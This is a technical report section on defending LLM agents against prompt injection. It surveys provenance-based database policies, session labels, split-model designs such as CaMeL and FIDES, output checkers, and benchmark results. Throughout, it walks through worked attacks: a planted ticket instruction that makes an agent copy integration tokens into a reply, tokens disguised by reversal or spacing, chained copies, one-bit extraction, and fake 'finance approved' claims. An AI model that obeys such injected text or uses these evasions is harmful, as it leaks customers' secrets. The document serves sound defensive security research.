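Schultz and Liskov also extended PHP and Python so that labels work in application code as well as in the database. When they moved two web applications to this platform, IFDB caught several security bugs and prevented leaks. IFDB ran a real web application as fast as ordinary PostgreSQL and was about 1% slower on a benchmark based on TPC-C, a standard test of order processing.

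Another problem was covert channels, which let someone infer hidden data from the way the database behaves. For example, if a table accepts each email address only once, a user who gets an error when entering an address learns that a hidden row already contains it.

Labels are harder to apply to an agent because the whole session must carry the label of everything the model has read (covered under limits on writing). Fixed labels also can't easily express a rule that depends on how a query combines rows, such as requiring every published statistic to include data from at least three people.

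### Provenance as sums and products

To enforce a rule like that, the database has to work out which rows contributed to each result. Database researchers write this provenance as a formula. Here is a small example with two tables, in which each row has a short name:

| Row | `customers.id` | `customers.name` |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | bakery |
| c₂ | 2 | garage |

| Row | `tickets.customer_id` | `tickets.hours` |
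|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 | 3 |
| t₂ | 1 | 4 |
| t₃ | 2 | 2 |

This query adds up the hours that staff spent on each customer:

```sql
select c.name, sum(t.hours)
from customers c join tickets t on t.customer_id = c.id
group by c.name;
```

| Name | Hours | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | 7 | c₁·t₁ + c₁·t₂ |
| garage | 2 | c₂·t₃ |

A product means that the rows were all required together, as a joined row requires both a customer and a ticket. A sum means that several combinations of rows contributed to the result, as the bakery's two tickets did to its total.

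The letters can stand for numbers. If each ticket's letter stands for its hours and each customer's letter for 1, the bakery's formula gives 1·3 + 1·4 = 7, the query's answer. If every letter stands for 1, the formula gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, the number of tickets used to compute the answer.

The database may run the query in a different order, for example by adding up each customer's hours before it looks up the name. The bakery's provenance is then c₁·(t₁ + t₂). This equals c₁·t₁ + c₁·t₂, but it contains three row references instead of four. A policy that counted references could therefore allow a query one day and refuse it the next because the database had changed its plan. The systems described below avoid this by multiplying out the brackets and then testing the list of products.

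### Writing a flow policy

The first of these systems was FlowGuard, which Summers and colleagues at Columbia University presented in January 2026. One of its policies guards against injected instructions. Every table has a `sanitized` column, which is false for any row a user or agent writes until a procedure has cleaned that row. The policy, which the researchers call conservative, drops any result that an unsanitised row contributed to.

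Its successor, Passant, followed in June 2026 with a policy language called PGN (Provenance Guard Notation). In *Data Flow Control*, Charlie Summers and Eugene Wu define these clauses:

| Clause | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `SOURCE` | The tables whose rows the policy is about. With `REQUIRED`, every write to the sink must draw on them. |
| `SINK` | The table that the policy protects against inserts and updates. Without it, the policy covers query results. |
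| `DIMENSION` | Other tables the condition may consult, such as a list of users and their roles. |
| `CONSTRAINT` | The condition that each new row and its provenance must meet. |
| `ON FAIL` | `REMOVE` drops the offending row and `KILL` cancels the whole statement. A builder can also supply a function, for example one that sends violations to a dashboard. |

The following PGN policy keeps tokens out of messages:

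```text
SOURCE integration_tokens
SINK support_messages
CONSTRAINT count(integration_tokens.token) = 0
ON FAIL KILL
```

It covers only statements that draw on the token table and write to the message table. The agent can still read tokens and still post messages, which is the combination that grants couldn't express. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent copy the tokens in a single statement, and the table holds two tokens, k₁ and k₂:

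```sql
insert into support_messages (ticket_id, body)
select 118, string_agg(token, ', ')
from integration_tokens;
```

1. Passant compares the statement with the policy. The statement reads `integration_tokens` and writes to `support_messages`, so the policy applies.
2. The new message would have the provenance k₁ + k₂. With each row standing for 1, the count is 2.
3. The constraint requires a count of 0, so the message fails.
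4. `KILL` raises an error and the database cancels the statement. Under `REMOVE`, the statement would succeed but add no message.

The policy still catches the message if the agent disguises the tokens. If the agent writes `reverse(token)`, the text changes but its provenance is still k₁ + k₂. The policy also catches some messages that contain no token, such as a "yes" that an attacker asks the agent to post if a token for the billing service exists. Passant rewrites `exists` as a join, so the token row counts as a contributor.

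Passant handles only monotonic queries, in which adding rows to a table never removes a result. A query with `not exists` is not monotonic, because a new row can make its result disappear. Summers and Wu leave such queries, and recursive ones, for future work. A builder would have to refuse both kinds if their answers could end up in a sink.

An agent could also copy the tokens into a third table and then copy them from there into a message. Passant checks one statement at a time, so in the second statement it would find only rows from the third table. A separate policy for each unsafe pair of tables prevents this, because a series of safe copies can't cause a leak. The five-table example would need eight policies, and the agent's role must not be allowed to create tables.

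PGN can also stop copies between rows of the same table, which took a separate short-lived role for each ticket under ordinary permissions:

```text
SOURCE support_messages AS earlier
SINK support_messages AS reply
CONSTRAINT earlier.ticket_id = reply.ticket_id
ON FAIL KILL
```

When a constraint uses a source column without an aggregate function such as `count`, PGN requires that column to have the same value in every contributing row. The agent can therefore quote the bakery's earlier messages in the bakery's ticket. The statement fails if the agent quotes the garage's messages there or combines messages from both businesses.

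### Checking provenance without storing it

One straightforward way to enforce these policies is to compute the provenance of every result and check it against them. Some tools rewrite the query so that the contributing rows appear alongside each result. Others modify the database engine to record row numbers as it runs the query. Both approaches can produce far more data than the original query returns.

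Passant adds only the values that the policy needs. For the token copy, the rewritten statement would look roughly like this:

```sql
insert into support_messages (ticket_id, body)
select ticket_id, body
from (
  select 118 as ticket_id,
         string_agg(token, ', ') as body,
         count(token) as n
  from integration_tokens
) as q
where n = 0;
```

This version drops the row, as `REMOVE` does. For `KILL`, Passant calls a function that raises an error. The database scans the token table once, keeps a running count, and never builds a list of contributing rows.

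In a larger query, Passant carries the count through each step. Following the formulas, it multiplies counts where the query joins tables and adds them where the query groups rows. This method, which Summers and Wu call Full-Push, works for conditions that use counts, sums, maximums and similar functions. For other conditions they offer Partial-Push, which reads the source table a second time to evaluate the condition.

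Passant only rewrites SQL, so it works with ordinary database engines but can check only the statements that pass through it. An agent that has the database password and can open its own connection can bypass every policy.

### What the checks cost

Summers and Wu measured the cost on TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries about an invented wholesale business. They used all the monotonic queries in the set and one policy on the largest table. The policy never rejected a row, because a policy that throws rows away early can make a query faster and hide the cost of checking. They ran each query five times after a warm-up. On the DuckDB engine, they compared Full-Push with methods that record provenance:

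| Method | What it keeps | Extra time on TPC-H |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Push | A running value for the policy's condition | Under 10%, except on one query |
| Modified engine | The numbers of contributing rows | 300% to 700% on queries that reduce many rows to a few results; couldn't run two of the queries |
| Rewriting to record provenance | A separate result row for each contributing combination | 2,000% to 75,000% on the worst queries |

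The exception for Full-Push contained an `exists` condition, which every method had to turn into a more expensive join.

They then compared Full-Push, Partial-Push and the provenance-recording rewrite on five engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. On average, Full-Push was slightly faster than running the queries with no policy. The check adds work, so the speedup probably comes from the engines choosing a different plan for the rewritten query. Partial-Push was slower than Full-Push on these queries, but considerably faster than recording provenance.

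A company may also want a separate policy for each customer. In one test, Passant applied up to a million policies that differed only in a threshold, such as the number of people who must contribute to a total. The time stayed constant because Passant needs to check only the strictest policy.

Asking a language model whether each query is safe worked poorly in one small test. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the same Columbia group, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 TPC-H queries, giving them the query, a simple policy and the first 100 results. The models took between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds and reached an F1 score of only 0.4. (F1 combines the share of violations a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect checker scores 1.) Newer models may do better. In an easier test in *Data Flow Control*, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes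 judging whether 1,000 updates followed the permitted order of steps in a business process, but it took about 100 times as long as Passant.

These experiments measured speed and accuracy on ordinary queries, and nobody tried to get around the policies. Most of the timings come from long analytical queries, where a small check is hard to notice. On the short updates in the business-process test, the check made up most of the extra time. This overhead matters little for a support agent, which spends far longer waiting for its model than for the database.

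### When the model types the token itself

Passant doesn't stop the two-step copy, in which the agent reads the tokens in one statement and types them into another. It allows the `select` because that statement doesn't write to a sink. The `insert` doesn't read from any table, so a policy with `integration_tokens` as its source doesn't apply.

Adding `REQUIRED` to the source would block the typed-in message, but also every ordinary reply. It works better for tables into which an agent should only ever copy. Summers and Wu use it to stop an accounting agent from claiming invented expenses:

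```text
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts
SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.id = Expenses.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every expense must now come from a real receipt with the same number, and the agent can't type one in. A support system could handle some replies the same way. The agent would only choose a standard reply, and the database would fill in the renewal date from the customer's record. Passant could then trace the whole message, because the agent would type none of it. The policy still can't cover replies that the model writes freely.

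Ang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking provenance within the database is not enough once data has left the query processor. They want a policy to give the same result whether the data travels through SQL, a Python program, a file or a prompt. Their July 2026 paper presents this as a research goal and doesn't describe a working system.

### Recording the agent's steps as tables

In September 2026, Summers, Wu and five colleagues narrowed the gap by moving the check from the database to the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls. Their system, *Environment Steering*, records the agent's work in its own small database. Each tool has one table for its arguments and another for its results, and a separate table holds the user's request. Before running a tool, the harness treats the call as an insert into that tool's argument table and applies the PGN policies to it. The harness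 checks the agent's final answer the same way.

Suppose the support agent has one tool that reads tokens and another that posts replies. A policy on the reply tool might look like this:

```text
SINK PostReplyInput R
DIMENSION ReadTokensOutput T
CONSTRAINT NOT contains(R.body, T.token)
ON FAIL RETRY('Do not put tokens in replies.')
```

The policy is modeled on one the researchers wrote to keep other patients' social security numbers out of an agent's answers. The harness kept the results of the earlier lookup, so it finds the token in the typed-in reply and blocks the reply.

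`RETRY` is new in this system. The harness returns the failed condition, an explanation and the names of the tables the arguments should come from. It then prompts the model to rewrite the call as an `insert ... select` statement. The model must name its sources in that statement, so the harness can trace them as Passant would.

On the first attempt, the harness still can't observe how the model arrived at the text. It compares the text with what the agent has read, which works only if a copied value stays recognisable. If an injected instruction tells the agent to put a space between the letters of the token, `contains` finds no match and the reply goes out. A match also doesn't prove where a value came from. For example, when a user asks a shopping agent to buy another T-shirt, one policy requires the product number in the basket to match that of the T-shirt in the user's order history.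 The number would pass even if the model had copied it from an attacker's message, though this would be harmless because it is the product the user wanted.

The researchers had a language model write most of their policies, and for a set of tests that included shopping tasks they told it to "guard the destination, never the content". For example, a policy may let the agent send email only to an address in the user's request, or block all payments if the request names no recipient. These are good rules against an injected instruction that sends data to a stranger's address, but they wouldn't have stopped the Supabase leak, because the attacker read the tokens in their own ticket, the one the developer had asked the agent to look at.

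Across four sets of agent tasks, attacks succeeded in 30% to 74% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% to 14% with the system's policies in place. AgentLeak, the set closest to the leaks in this report, has 2,000 tasks that test whether agents reveal private records. On these tasks, the policies cut the attack success rate by an average of 67 percentage points across five open-weight models. AgentLeak doesn't measure whether the agent completed its task, so this result doesn't show how many legitimate answers the policies blocked.

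The researchers compared their system with nine other defences on AgentDyn, a set of shopping, coding and everyday tasks, using the Qwen3 235B model. Their system stopped every attack, and the agent completed 61% of its tasks. Each of the other defences either let many attacks through or kept the agent from doing much of its work.

The explanations in `RETRY` accounted for much of its effect on task completion. Ending the task at the first violation stopped nearly as many attacks, but the share of completed tasks fell by 36 percentage points compared with no defence. With a vague error message, the share fell by about 10 points. With a specific message, it was 6.5 points higher than with no defence, because the message often arrived just as an injected instruction had diverted the agent from its task.

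Several choices in these tests favoured the system. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a separate policy for each task from the user's request and a list of the tools, and the researchers corrected the early policies by hand and used them as examples. A company whose staff make new requests all day would need to generate policies continuously, without this correction. Some policies were too strict, and on one set of tasks they reduced the number that Kimi K2.5 completed.

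The attacks in two of the sets used a single standard wording, so the results don't cover attackers who know the policies and try to get past them. AgentDyn puts injected instructions in the same documents as information the agent needs. For those cases, the researchers added a language model that looks for instructions in the text, so the 0% on AgentDyn depends partly on a detector that an attacker might learn to fool.

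## Limiting what an agent may write after reading private data

A check that searches each reply for a copied token fails if an injected instruction makes the agent disguise the token. In a stricter check, the program that runs the agent's tool calls records who is allowed to read everything the agent has read so far. It refuses any write that anyone else could see, whatever the wording.

### Labelling the whole session

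This record is the session's label, and it starts as "everyone". Each time the agent reads a source, the program removes anyone who isn't allowed to read that source. The program allows a write only if everyone who can read the sink is still in the label. This is the subset rule, applied while the agent runs and only to what it has read. An agent that has access to the tokens but hasn't read them can still reply to customers.

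In the two-statement version of the Supabase leak, the label changes as follows:

| What the agent does | Who can read the source or sink | Session label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the developer's request | treated as public | everyone |
| Reads the messages in ticket 118 | customer, support staff, developer | customer, support staff, developer |
| Reads `integration_tokens` | developer | developer |
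| Tries to add a message to ticket 118 | customer, support staff, developer | refused |

The program refuses the message because the customer and the support staff are no longer in the label. It doesn't need to find the token in the text or recognise the injected instruction, so writing the token backwards makes no difference.

Every tool call has to pass through this program. Costa and colleagues put the check in the loop that runs the agent, just before each call. If the system prompt told the model to keep the same record instead, enforcement would depend on the model, which the attacker's text can influence.

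The program can also catch a copy made in a single SQL statement, but only if it parses each statement and counts every table the statement reads as a source. Otherwise, a flow policy in the database has to catch it.

Checking the text of each write also misses implicit flows, as when an agent closes a ticket only if a rival company has unpaid invoices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap and prove explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent passes along but not what someone can infer from which tools it calls. They think closing the gap would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid every publicly visible write after the agent has read anything secret.

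### How labels build up

Even the simple rule soon blocks ordinary work, because reading can remove people from the label but never add them. After the agent has read the tokens, the developer might ask it to tell the customer that the team has found the fault. The reply contains no secret, but the program blocks it and every other reply to a customer until the session ends. An agent working through a queue of tickets has the same problem. Once it has read both the bakery's ticket and the garage's, only staff remain in its label, so it can't reply to either business.

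Researchers call this label creep. It follows from treating everything in the context as a source for each later write.

The easiest remedy is to start a new session for each ticket, which resets the label. A summary carried over from the old session has to keep the old label, or private data could enter the new session unlabeled. It also helps to label data in smaller pieces. In Costa and colleagues' design, each field of a tool result can have its own label, so a program could show the model a customer's plan while holding back a staff note in the same record.

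Costa and colleagues describe a more ambitious remedy by Siddiqui and others, which identifies the messages that influenced the model's response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels and is about as useful as the original.

### Giving the reading and the acting to separate models

A builder can also keep untrusted text away from the model that takes actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an agent reads it. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

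The dual LLM pattern, one of the six, comes from Willison. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, the code stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then call `send_email` with `$VAR` as the address, and the code fills in the real address only when it runs the call.

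Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a related design to an agent that answers questions about SQL databases. In the ordinary version, the model writes a query, reads the rows, writes Python code to analyse or chart them, and repeats this until it judges the answer good enough. Anyone who can put text in the database can inject an instruction at each pass. In the safer version, the model commits to the query and the analysis code beforehand, and the code processes the rows without the model ever reading them.

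In the Supabase case, the model would write a `select` for the latest ticket, and the program would show the rows on the developer's screen without passing them to the model, so the model would not read the planted text.

The drawback is that the model can't see the rows, so it can't notice that its query was wrong or the data incomplete. The design also doesn't control who sees the answer, even though one of the sample questions asks for the distribution of salaries in a department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that running the Python code in a sandbox doesn't prevent such a leak either.

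A design called map-reduce suits jobs that need many customers' text, such as summarising the week's complaints. A separate model without tools reads each ticket and returns only a category from a fixed list, such as "billing" or "delivery". Ordinary code then counts the categories. Malicious text in a ticket can cause that ticket to be misclassified but can't affect how other tickets are classified.

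Splitting the agent limits the actions an injected instruction can cause, but not what the agent writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that answers a message using information from the user's mailbox. An instruction hidden in the incoming message can make the quarantined model put extra private information in the draft, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. The privileged model then sends the draft without reading it. The same could happen to a support agent if its quarantined model received the bakery's ticket together with the garage's invoices. A builder therefore has to restrict the data the quarantined model receives or label its output.

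### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a rule of thumb for dividing up such work, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. A helpdesk could divide its work like this:

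| Agent | Outsiders' text | Private data | Can write or send | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sorter | yes | no | yes | Gives each new ticket a category |
| Staff analyst | yes | yes | no | Compares complaints with account records for one employee |
| Billing assistant | no | yes | yes | Sends invoices from the company's own records |

The rule is similar to the lethal trifecta, but its last property is wider and includes any change, so it also covers an injected instruction that deletes records.

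Neither test compares who can read the source data with who can read what the agent writes. An agent limited to one customer's records fails both tests but can still be safe. The billing assistant passes the Rule of Two but could still email the garage's invoice to the bakery by mistake. The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time, so a builder has to check what one agent saves for another. If the ticket sorter can write free text in a customer's record, the billing assistant may read an outsider's instruction there the next day.

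### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a split agent with labels on individual values. Suppose an employee asks it to answer ticket 118 with the customer's renewal date. The privileged model might write this program:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(118)
customer = get_customer(ticket.customer_id)
text = quarantined_llm("Answer the customer's question.",
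                       ticket.body, customer.renewal_date)
post_reply(118, text)
```

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the employee's request, before any tool has run.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, although it describes data and doesn't grant access to anything.
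3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and drafts the reply. The interpreter gives the draft the restrictions of both the ticket and the renewal date.
4. Before `post_reply` runs, the interpreter checks the draft's record against the policy for that tool. The policy can require that everyone who reads the ticket may receive the text.

An instruction in the ticket to read the token table reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The program has no line that reads tokens, and nothing in the ticket can add one. Labels also build up more slowly than when one label covers the whole session. Even if another line of the program read the tokens, the reply would stay unrestricted as long as no token went into it.

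Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. A program written in advance also can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever this ticket needs", because the right steps depend on text the privileged model never reads.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the agent writes code in stages in Haskell, a language where a function's type states what effects it may have. The builder writes the policy as types, and a type checker rejects any code that breaks the policy before the program runs. The agent's program can read a search result and pass it to another agent, whose code must satisfy the same policy or a stricter one. A builder could start one such agent per customer, each with access only to that customer's data.

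Zhou and colleagues report that this approach completed more tasks than CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks with injected attacks. But the builder has to write the whole application in Haskell or a similar language.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the previous result. It hides only the data that would tighten the session label. Each piece of data has a set of permitted readers and an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted.

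1. A tool returns a result with a label on the whole result or on each field.
2. The planner, the code that manages the model's context, compares these labels with the session's. If a field would tighten the session label, the planner stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. The model receives the other fields as usual.
3. The model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call. The planner substitutes the stored value and its label.
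4. Before the call runs, the loop checks it against the policy. One policy requires a consequential call to come from trusted data. Another requires that everyone who can read the destination may read the argument.

The planning model sometimes needs to know what a variable contains. It can inspect the variable, which adds the content to its context and makes the context's label more restrictive. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the content in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

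In the Supabase case, the customer's message is untrusted, so the planner would hide it from the model. If the model inspected the message and then followed the planted instruction, the session would already be untrusted and the loop would block any post.

FIDES can also handle a case where a support agent has to tell a customer whether a stored token matches the one in an error log. Both tokens stay in variables, and a quarantined model compares them and answers yes or no. If the policy permits releasing that answer, the agent can reply without either token entering its context.

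Each such answer reveals only one bit, but an attacker who can choose the questions can collect many. A random 20-character token from a 64-character alphabet holds 120 bits, so 120 well-chosen questions would reveal all of it. The builder should fix the questions in advance or limit their number.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy check, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables is not enough by itself. With the check on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the check off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and newer models may handle the variables better.

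### Data that outlives a session

A session's label disappears when the session ends, but the agent may have saved the data. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that reuse results from earlier requests, such as a supplier's invoice that an agent stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday.

SPA stores each result in separate parts: the value, its label, and a description of what the result is and why an earlier request produced it. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the description, so instructions hidden in the invoice never reach it. The model can still write a step that retrieves the invoice, and the retrieval restores Monday's label along with the value.

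The model writes a complete plan for each request, and SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, the request ends. SPA doesn't tell the model why, so nobody can use a series of refusals to steer the model towards a plan that passes.

Unlike FIDES, SPA also checks the data a plan uses to decide whether to run a step. If a plan says to close a ticket when a rival has unpaid invoices, the `close_ticket` step inherits the label of the invoices, and SPA rejects the plan if the tool's policy doesn't allow data that restricted.

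Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into several requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, for planning.

| Test | Flow checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

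Planning before reading provided nearly all the protection. On AgentDojo, adding the flow checks stopped only four more of the 949 attacks from succeeding, and the agent completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without them. About 53% of runs ended because SPA rejected the plan, usually because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required more trusted input. Some legitimate tasks, such as paying a supplier's invoice, require this.

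The checks may still be useful, because Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack barely tests delayed attacks through stored data, in which someone plants a false account number for the agent to use later. They suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting separate trust requirements for each argument, or by adding an explicit check that raises a value's trust.

### Tracing a flow afterwards

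*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines an agent's logs after the agent has run but doesn't block anything. It looks for untrusted text that influenced a sensitive action, including text the agent saved in one session and used in another.

For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first checks the arguments for planted markers, strings or meaning that match the untrusted text the agent has read. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the untrusted text had been neutral. This second step is for cases where the agent copies none of that text, as when a false policy email makes it forward other messages to an attacker.

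A comparison of NeuroTaint with FIDES used 400 test scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text influenced a sensitive action.

| System | Real flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

In this comparison, FIDES treated a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence that data had flowed from one to the other, even if the agent had ignored the source. It therefore raised false alarms on more than half of the harmless runs. In a system that blocks calls, each of these alarms would stop legitimate work.

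The gap between FIDES and NeuroTaint is probably smaller than the scores suggest. FIDES raised no alarms, right or wrong, on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a faulty connection than a weakness of labels. It found 108 of 160 flows on the other 16. The researchers also designed the test around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, and the systems scored about the same on two older sets of attacks. NeuroTaint is useful for finding out how a leak happened, but by then the customer may have read the private data in the ticket.

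### Checking each outgoing text against the records

FlowSeal, a system from September 2026, avoids label build-up by examining what the agent is about to send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes it in these steps:

1. The owner of the private records, or an automatic process, registers each record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. As the agent reads, a program notes which records appear in the results. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both.
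3. When the agent writes or shares something, the program looks at the destination. It allows approved recipients, blocks banned ones and sends everything else to a checker.
4. The checker is a separate model call that receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed text. It answers "safe" or "blocked".

The checker can allow an ordinary reply even after the agent has read private records. The program calls the checker every time, so the agent's own model can't skip it. The drawback is that the final decision depends on a model's judgement. The paper proves that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient through a write unless the checker makes a mistake.

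FlowSeal was tested against people who disguise their requests for private information, without injecting instructions. In one attack, someone sends the agent true and false statements about a person and asks it to delete those that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. This attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose only defence was a carefully written prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. For another attack, which asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, the extraction rate fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence.

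In a test where the checker always returned "blocked", which is close to the plain session rule, the page-filling attack extracted 1.3% of the items and the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When the checker always returned "safe", the attack extracted 24.9% of the items and the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks.

The checker can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, and the researchers expect that someone could split one fact across several harmless-looking messages to get past it. They also did not test prompt injection, which matters for a support agent because a reply that quotes a customer's ticket could include an instruction aimed at the checker.

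In the algorithm Costa and colleagues published for FIDES, the loop checks the policy in ordinary code. This contradicts the paper's criticism that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model.

### Releasing data on purpose

Some replies have to contain private data. Suppose the bakery asks what it owes on invoice 2041. In the five-table example, only the developer may read `invoices`, so once the agent reads the invoice, a program that enforces session labels refuses any reply to the bakery. Someone with authority over the data must declassify the answer before the agent can send it.

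For invoices, the owner would normally be the finance department. FlowSeal asks the owner for consent each time, which can leave permitted work undone. When the researchers turned their attacks into legitimate requests and told the owners to consent, FlowSeal's agent delivered 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% under the prompt-based defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

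A standing rule avoids the repeated questions. The finance department might decide that a customer may always learn the number, amount and due date of its own invoices. A trusted program can apply the rule with a fixed query:

```sql
select number, amount_due, due_date
from invoices
where number = $1
  and customer_id = (select customer_id from tickets where id = $2);
```

The model supplies the invoice number, and the program takes the ticket number from the page the employee has open. The program then labels these three values as readable by the bakery and the support staff. The session keeps its old label, so the model can't write the reply from its existing context. Instead, the program can put the released values into a standard sentence or start a new session that contains only those values and the ticket.

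Releasing the values separately matters because an attacker will try to widen the exception. If the rule allowed any reply that quotes an invoice, an injected instruction could make the agent quote the invoice and add a token underneath. The query also leaves out free-text columns such as an invoice's notes, where staff may have written something the customer shouldn't read.

An attacker may also pretend that the owner has agreed, for example by writing "finance has approved this" in the ticket. In the FlowSeal tests, attacks that invented urgency, authority or consent extracted up to 32.5% of the sensitive items despite one prompt-based defence. FlowSeal, which asks the owner for consent in a separate request, leaked at most 0.3%.

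Costa and colleagues describe a more general safeguard, robust declassification, which permits a release only when untrusted data did not influence the decision. A support agent could then send invoice 2041 on an employee's instruction, but not on an instruction in a ticket. So either the employee must name the invoice, or the finance department's rule must be safe for any invoice named in the ticket.

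The fixed query meets that condition as long as its inputs are correct. If the garage asks for invoice 2041, the query returns nothing, because the garage's ticket has a different `customer_id`. But an agent that can update `tickets` could follow an instruction to change that column to the bakery's number and then request the invoice. The agent's role therefore must not have permission to change any column that the release rule relies on.

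## What warnings, filters and human approval add

A fixed query can release an invoice total safely because someone wrote the query before the attacker's ticket arrived. But most support replies are free text, which the agent has to write after reading the customer's message. A builder can still make a leak less likely by warning the model, filtering the text that goes in and out, or having a person approve each write. All three still leave a way for private data to get out, so a persistent attacker may eventually succeed.

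### Warnings around query results

In mid-2025 Supabase changed its MCP server to wrap every SQL result in a warning that discourages the model from following commands in the data. Its engineers also wrote automated tests to confirm that the attack failed even against weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5. One of them reported on Hacker News that the changes had "significantly lowered the chances" of a successful attack. The company also experimented with classifiers, models that check text for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

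Supabase's server is open source, so an attacker can read the warning, install a copy and test different wordings against it before filing a real ticket. The automated tests cover only the attacks the engineers thought of. A commenter in the same discussion wondered how to explain to a security team that the best available defence was "asking an LLM nicely" to keep secrets.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested a stronger form of injection on leading models in *ChatInject*. They found that it raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from about 5% to 32%, and that defences made of extra prompt text did little against it. A warning is still worth including, because it adds only a few words to each result and stops careless attacks.

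### How often models obey injected instructions

Newer models resist injection much better than those of 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces its comparison of how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
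|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic, whose models ranked first, built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

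PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports higher attack success rates for the same models. It gives agents long office tasks with attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found, and apparently runs each test five times. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3%. Among newer models, the rate was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for Astra and Fable are about four points, so the results don't show which of the two is more resistant. Grok 4.5 did far worse, at 91.4%. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work, but real attackers would choose them too.

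The results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic measured no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

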